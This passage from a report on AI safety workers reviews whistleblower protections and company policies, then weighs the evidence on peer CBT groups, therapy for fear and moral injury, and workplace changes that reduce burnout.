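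The service's launch post, *Launching Third Opinion*, argues that people who can't check a concern may stop feeling responsible for it, take a personal risk over something harmless, or leak information just to find out whether they are right. An outside opinion could prevent some of these mistakes. But experts who don't know the details can only say whether something would be dangerous in general, and in a very specialised field the question itself might reveal who asked it.

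Psst.org, another non-profit, tries to connect insiders who would not speak up alone. Insiders can store information in its encrypted "digital safe", and its staff look for others with similar concerns. This could help with the thresholds in Granovetter's model, since people could find out that colleagues agree before anyone takes a public risk.

### What companies publish

Most employees raise a concern inside the company first, so the company's own rules may matter more to them than any law. *Call on AI companies* reports that when AIWI launched its transparency campaign, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies it looked at that had published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says the policy offers few specific protections and criticises it for sending reports through the legal team, which would also defend OpenAI if the whistleblower sued. Anthropic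 was planning to publish its policy at the time.

A published policy lets outsiders check what a company promises but not whether it keeps the promise, so AIWI also looks at whether companies publish results. If a company reported that its staff raised 40 safety concerns in a year, that it upheld 15, and that 12 of those led to a change, employees would have a much better idea of whether speaking up was worthwhile. They would also need to know how serious the concerns were, because a company could fix a dozen small problems and ignore the most important one.

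### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to restrict what their staff disclose. A rival could copy a training method, and a hostile government could use details of a security flaw to steal a model. An employee who shows a journalist exactly how to make a model give instructions for a weapon may help people who want to build one. Joshua Achiam's objection to the "Right to Warn" letter also applies, since managers who expect leaks may stop telling safety staff about their plans.

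These arguments are stronger against telling the press than against telling a regulator. American law already treats the two somewhat differently. Since 2016, people have been able to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade-secret law, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law has to rely on newer laws such as SB 53.

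Employers can also argue that someone who expects to be fired for poor work could file a safety report first to gain protection. A rule that presumes retaliation for 90 days would make her harder to dismiss. SB 53 lets companies discipline people for unrelated conduct, although they may have to defend the decision in court.

The hardest case is an employee who has told her managers and the government about a danger, and neither has acted. A complete ban on going public would protect companies' secrets even when the authorities had failed. The EU's approach seems more sensible to us because it allows going public as a last resort. Someone who goes public can usually describe the danger without explaining how to exploit it.

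### What older laws achieved

Laws like these could keep people working by reducing what they stand to lose by speaking up, or by making it more likely that somebody acts on the warning.

Sarbanes-Oxley's early record in whistleblower cases is discouraging. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the public company. Congress extended the law to cover subsidiaries in 2010. The legal scholar Richard Moberly (2007) examined the first three years of decisions and found that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of those they took to an administrative judge. Some of the other cases settled, and some complaints were presumably weak.

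Even a strong case can take many years. UBS fired Trevor Murray, a research analyst, in 2012, after he complained that colleagues had pressed him to skew reports that were supposed to be independent. A jury found for him in 2017. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2024 on what whistleblowers have to prove, but in 2025 an appeals court threw out the verdict over a jury instruction and ordered a new trial. SB 53 and the federal bill use essentially the same "contributing factor" test that applied in Murray's case.

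Court records can also make a law look weaker than it is. If a company's lawyer warns a manager that firing a critic would be illegal, and the manager backs down, no case is filed, and nobody knows how often this happens.

Evidence that warnings can change what companies do is more encouraging. The accounting researcher Jaron Wilde (2017) found that after employees filed Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints, their companies became less likely to misreport their finances than similar companies, and the effect lasted at least two years. Many of these employees probably lost their cases, so a warning may improve a company's behaviour without helping the person who gave it. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more had fewer serious lawsuits and paid less in government fines. Better-run companies may encourage more reports, so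 this does not show that the reports were the cause.

The invented engineer from the discussion of Vroom's theory shows why both effects matter. He saw a 5% chance that his report would stop a launch and a 50% chance that it would damage his career, which gave a total of −2.25. If a law halved the risk to his career, the total would rise to −0.9, and the theory would still predict that he stays silent. With protection alone, the risk would have to fall to about 8% for the total to reach zero. If the law also tripled the chance of stopping the launch to 15%, halving the risk would be enough to reach zero.

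Whether a warning leads to action depends heavily on the recipient's powers. AIWI's collection of 6 named cases and 16 anonymous reports includes an insider whose safety reports to American regulators contributed to the recall of 2 million vehicles. Those regulators already had the power to investigate and order recalls. The collection is not a representative sample, but this case shows how much a regulator's powers can add to a warning.

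AI insiders in the United States usually have no such regulator to go to. According to LawAI, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. A covered employee could therefore report a lawful but very dangerous model and keep her job without anyone acting on the report. The Attorney General can at least seek a penalty if a company broke its own safety framework. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and require it to withdraw a model from the European market.

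We know of no study that tests whether legal protection keeps AI safety researchers in their jobs longer. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary does not have to cover what happened to the employees or whether the companies changed anything.

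## Therapy, peer groups and changes to the job: what has been tested

A critic whom the law protects from being fired may still sleep badly. She might see a therapist, join a support group, or persuade her employer to change her hours. Researchers have tested all three, though mostly on doctors, veterans and office workers. The best-documented programme for people in or near AI safety is the CBT Lab, a set of online groups from Rethink Wellbeing, a small Dutch non-profit.

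### Rethink Wellbeing's peer groups

The groups teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change habits of thought and behaviour that keep them unhappy. They draw on its "third wave", which relies more on accepting painful thoughts and less on arguing with them. For eight weeks, each participant meets four to six peers online for 90 minutes a week, with a trained volunteer leading the session. Between sessions, participants do workbook exercises on problems such as perfectionism, procrastination and low mood. After week eight, they practise on their own until a last session in week 12. Rethink Wellbeing says the programme takes four to five hours a week in total. A clinical psychologist supervises it.

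The programme is free, apart from a $200 deposit that participants get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. Most participants hear about it through the effective altruism community. They have included staff of the Center for AI Safety and 80,000 Hours, and about a third have been students. The programme does not accept people in acute crisis. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead wrote in 2026 that AI safety would be a priority for the next round, but there are no separate results for people who work in that field.

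Demand seems high. Rethink Wellbeing reported that more than 350 people applied in 2023 and 42 took part. One directory lists 80 therapists and coaches, yet a coach who had served the same community for nearly five years reported only about a dozen inquiries outside conferences. Price may explain the difference, since an hour of coaching or therapy typically costs $100 to $200.

*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence, though it had not yet passed peer review. It covers 218 people over three years. The table shows their average score on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24, on which 10 is the usual threshold for suspecting a depressive disorder.

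| Year | Before | After 12 weeks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 22% |
| 2024 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 26% |
| 2025 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 28% |

Anxiety also fell each year, but the drop was statistically significant only in 2025. Attendance averaged 81% to 90%, which is high for a voluntary online course.

None of these people were compared with an untreated group. People tend to apply for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better three months later anyway. Michael Posternak and Ivan Miller (2001) pooled studies of depressed patients on waiting lists and found that symptoms fell by about 10% to 15% without treatment. Those patients were more ill than the typical CBT Lab participant, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that time alone could explain perhaps half of the improvement.

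### The claim of four to eight extra hours

The operations lead also wrote that the free programme could raise productivity by four to eight hours a week, which is 10 to 20% of a 40-hour week.

Rethink Wellbeing's figure of eight hours for 2024 is the sum of two estimates. Participants reported working 2.7 more hours per week. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the organisation converted into another 5.2 hours. For the second estimate, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much their health had affected their productivity over the past week. A drop from 4 to 2 on that scale counts as 5.4 extra hours for someone who works 27 hours a week. Nobody checked whether participants produced more, and after twelve weeks in a group they liked, they might well have rated themselves more kindly.

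The extra hours at work are more concrete but a doubtful sign of success. Difficulty switching off was the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey, so some participants may have needed to work less. The average also leaves out 11 of the 59 people who started, because eight dropped out and three did not complete the final survey. If those 11 gained nothing, the average gain for all 59 falls from 8 hours to about 6.5.

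After its 2023 pilot, Rethink Wellbeing acknowledged that the programme might not have caused the improvement and planned a randomised trial for 2024. The study it registered that year, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, was not randomised. Participants chose between versions of the programme, which served as controls for one another. The organisation says that everyone therefore got some form of help.

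One version had three group sessions instead of nine. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference between its results and those of the full programme, but with 43 people in the shorter version and 57 in the full one, the study could easily have missed a difference. Even if the results were equal, that could mean either that a few sessions are enough or that participants would have improved without any.

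Rethink Wellbeing also argues that its results resemble those of randomised trials of similar courses. This is weaker support than it sounds, because its before-and-after results include natural recovery, which randomised trials subtract by using a control group. Few randomised trials have tested online self-help groups for depression, according to *Efficacy of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Online Self-Help Group for Depression*, a 2026 report of one such trial.

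We think the programme probably helps some people, but we would not rely on the reported gain in hours. An overestimate may not matter much, because the course takes 48 to 60 hours over twelve weeks, and a true gain of two hours a week would make up for that time in about six months, if it lasted that long. A proper test looks feasible. With more applicants than places, Rethink Wellbeing could randomly choose who starts now and who starts three months later. About 100 people in each group would give it a good chance of detecting an effect of the size it reports.

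One reader of the 2023 results worried that advertising therapy as a way to get more done could add to the pressure that makes people ill. The programme manager replied that productivity attracts people to the programme, and that the sessions try to make their self-worth depend less on how productive they are. Rethink Wellbeing was still advertising gains of about eight hours a week, about six of them "impactful", when it opened applications for 2026.

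### What therapists notice about AI safety workers

A psychotherapist who treats AI safety workers described several typical problems in 2023, using disguised examples. One client quit his job at a company that studied ageing because he expected advanced AI either to kill everyone or to cure ageing without him. He also wondered whether flossing was worthwhile. A student spent every waking hour on AI safety until he burned out, then became depressed because he could no longer work on it. A computer scientist found the arguments for the danger convincing but doubted her own judgement, because many experts she respected thought people who worried about it were odd. These are one therapist's observations and don't measure how common each problem is.

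Hannah Boettcher, a therapist who focuses on people trying to do a lot of good, describes in 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025) their habit of turning questions about their projects into questions about themselves. Asking what a project lacks, and whether something else would do more good, is a sensible way to improve it. But any project could be better, and people who ask the same questions about themselves will always conclude that they aren't good enough. Boettcher tries to help clients separate their worth from their performance.

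She has also struggled with the belief that any unused capacity is a moral error. A rough estimate that one career in AI safety averts 49 microdooms can make this belief worse. Over 40 years of 230 working days, and counting only people now alive, that is about 40 expected lives a day. A guilty researcher could conclude that a day off means 40 more deaths, but this wrongly assumes that someone can work every day and still get as much done on each. Boettcher points out that people who use all their spare energy are always close to exhaustion and risk needing a much longer break later.

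The psychotherapist does not think the type of therapy matters much. She thinks a client's trust in the therapist and belief that therapy might work are better predictors of success. Kuhlmeier and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since a group that learned a different method, Internal Family Systems, did not differ reliably from the CBT groups either. For AI safety workers, trust may be the harder of the two. The psychotherapist gives the example of a woman whose previous therapist treated her fear of AI as irrational, which made her more anxious and left her feeling that nobody understood her.

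### When the fear is reasonable

That therapist may have been using a standard CBT exercise. The client writes down a frightening thought, rates how strongly she believes it, and lists the evidence for and against it. She then writes a more balanced version and rates her belief again. A nervous passenger might start 60% sure that her plane will crash. When she weighs some turbulence against millions of safe landings, her estimate drops to almost nothing, and her fear usually drops too.

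Greenberg pointed out that people who work on existential risk have usually reviewed the evidence already. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% will probably reach the same estimate if she reviews it again. Even if her estimate is too high, a therapist is unlikely to know enough about AI to show her why.

The exercise can still help with beliefs related to the fear. She may think she has to check the news every hour, or that a colleague who goes home at six doesn't care. She can test the first belief by checking once a day for two weeks and noting whether she missed anything she could have acted on.

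Therapists often treat the fear itself with acceptance and commitment therapy, part of the third wave of cognitive behavioral therapy. Clients learn to notice a thought without having to settle it or get rid of it, and to do what matters to them while it is still there. When Boettcher herself thinks that she could be working, she acknowledges that the thought is about something important, then "unhooks" from it and keeps her evening free.

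The best evidence for treating a reasonable fear comes from cancer survivors, whose illness may come back. Phyllis Butow and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 222 of them to relaxation training or to a five-session therapy called ConquerFear. In ConquerFear, therapists taught survivors to control their attention, let worries pass without arguing with them, and plan their lives around what they valued. Fear fell more in this group than in the relaxation group, and the difference remained six months later. The therapists did not have to convince anyone that the cancer was gone for good. The therapy might work less well for AI safety researchers, because they study the danger all day, while survivors can leave most of the watching to scheduled check-ups.

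Some distress comes from the goal rather than the danger. The psychiatrist Randy Nesse told 80,000 Hours that he used to urge depressed patients never to give up. He later began asking them whether their efforts were working, for example when someone planned to apply to medical school for a fifth time. Someone rejected by every AI safety fellowship may get more from that conversation than from treatment for low mood. Nesse also warned that the question isn't simple, because many people who achieve great things fail repeatedly first.

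Some people in the field believe that confidentiality agreements prevent staff from discussing their work in therapy. When one person made this claim online in 2026, another asked whether OpenAI really forbids it. We know of no published policy or agreement that confirms the claim. A client can usually tell a therapist that her manager overruled her about something dangerous without giving technical details. But she may keep quiet if she isn't sure what she is allowed to say. A company could easily help by stating in writing what its staff may tell a therapist.

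### Treatments for moral injury

Acceptance may not be enough for someone who believes she has already done something terrible. The largest relevant trial we know of is by Brett Litz and colleagues (2024), who studied 174 American veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder that stemmed from a traumatic loss or a moral injury. Half received adaptive disclosure, in which the veteran describes the event in detail, imagines confessing it to a compassionate person whose moral judgement he respects, and says aloud what that person would reply. The others received a therapy that dealt only with their current problems. Veterans who had adaptive disclosure improved more in their functioning at work, at home and with friends.

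Sonya Norman and colleagues (2022) tested a shorter treatment on 145 veterans who felt guilty about something that happened in war. Over six sessions, each veteran and a therapist examined what the veteran had known at the time and who else had contributed to it. Guilt, depression and post-traumatic stress fell more than they did with supportive counselling.

The hypothetical red-teamer who signed a launch form before criminals attacked a hospital could do the same exercise. Her manager and the criminals also made choices that led to a patient's death. She might decide that she was wrong to sign but stop believing that she alone killed the patient. This is more honest than telling her that she did nothing wrong, and she is more likely to still believe it after thinking it over.

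Both trials studied people, mostly men, with severe symptoms that often followed violence far more direct than anything a software tester does. They had also left the war. An employee who is still at the company may face another launch form next month, and we know of no trial that has treated people while the cause of the injury continued.

### Training the person or changing the job

Employers usually find it easier to offer an app or a course than to change how they run launches. *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) compared British workers who had used such programmes, including resilience training, mindfulness and well-being apps, with colleagues who hadn't. The survey covered 46,336 workers in 233 organisations. Participants were no better off on any of several measures of well-being. The one exception was volunteering, according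 to Fortune (2024).

The study's weakness is that it surveyed people only once. For example, people who sign up for a resilience course might start at 60 on a 100-point well-being scale, while their colleagues are at 65. If the course raised them by 5 points, a survey taken afterwards would show no difference between the groups, and the course would look useless. Fleming examined this possibility but could not rule it out with this kind of data. Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre itself attributes the slightly negative results of some programmes to this sort of selection. Selection could also make volunteering look more beneficial than it is, since happier people may have more energy to volunteer.

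Experiments get around much of this problem. Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2017), in *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians*, pooled 20 comparisons with 1,550 doctors, nearly all from randomised trials. On a 54-point scale of emotional exhaustion, they estimated average scores of:

- 17.9 for doctors who got no intervention
- 16.2 for those who got training, such as mindfulness or communication skills
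- 13.9 for those whose hospital or practice changed the job

Training did help a little, so Fleming's result shouldn't be taken as proof that it never does. Changing the job helped more than twice as much, but that finding rests on only eight comparisons. Five of them tested only rearranged shifts or reduced workloads, and some of the more ambitious programmes also included training. The two approaches were also tested in different workplaces, and the difference between their effects was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). None of the studies selected doctors who were already badly burned out, so they provide little evidence on how to help somebody close to collapse.

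In an experiment by Brian Lucas and colleagues (2012), senior hospital doctors worked some of their ward duty in two-week blocks and some in four-week blocks. Fewer of them reported severe burnout with the shorter blocks, and their patients did no worse, although trainees rated their teaching lower. The AI Security Institute could try something similar by moving people between urgent tests of new models and slower research. It would need enough trained testers to cover each rotation, and would lose some time to handovers.

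Evidence on giving employees more control over their work is thinner. Matt Egan and colleagues (2007) reviewed 18 studies of workplace changes meant to do this. None was randomised, but most of those with a comparison group found some benefit to health, especially mental health. In two of the studies, the employer was cutting jobs at the same time, and health got worse. More control may therefore do little to help an ethics team that expects to be laid off.

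Josie Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2017) gave some managers in an Australian fire service a four-hour course on supporting staff with mental health problems. Over the next six months, work-related sick leave fell among the trained managers' staff and rose among the staff of other managers. The difference was barely statistically significant, but such a short course may be worth trying in an organisation whose managers leave expectations unclear.

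We know of no trial of longer contracts. A funder could run one by randomly giving equally promising applicants either six months or two years of funding, then comparing the two groups' health and research.

Some changes help in both ways. A participant in the 2026 discussion of Greenberg's survey had worked in another safety-critical industry, where people responsible for similar problems at different companies met regularly to work on them. Although the meetings were not meant as support groups, the participant no longer felt alone with a difficult safety issue. Similar meetings between AI companies would also give people something to do together besides examine one another's feelings, which lowers the risk of the group becoming too intense. The companies would have to agree on what their staff could share.

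### Which problems therapy can reach

Most of the complaints in this field have a part that a therapist can treat and a part that only an employer or funder can change:

| Problem | What therapy might change | What an employer or funder might change |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | Compulsive checking, guilt about rest | Launch schedules, staffing, messages at night |
| A sense of achieving little | Self-worth that depends on results | Power to delay a launch, news of what became of each recommendation |
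| Fear about the next contract | Judgement about when to stop applying | Longer grants, earlier decisions |
| Moral injury | Excessive blame for a past event | A right to refuse to sign, a part in the repair |

Therapy has the strongest evidence when the problem is depression or anxiety, for which many randomised trials support therapy in general. Among changes to the job, the evidence is best for changes to hours and workload. Someone who is seriously unwell should not wait for her employer to make such changes before seeking therapy, which can also help her decide whether to stay. She should be able to choose a therapist who doesn't report to the company, because some employers have used psychiatric referrals against whistleblowers.

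An organisation can often tell whether to support the individual or change the job by looking at how others have fared in it. If one tester in ten is struggling, she may need individual support. But if three people in a row have burned out in the same post, the fourth probably will too, however good her therapist is, unless the organisation changes the post.
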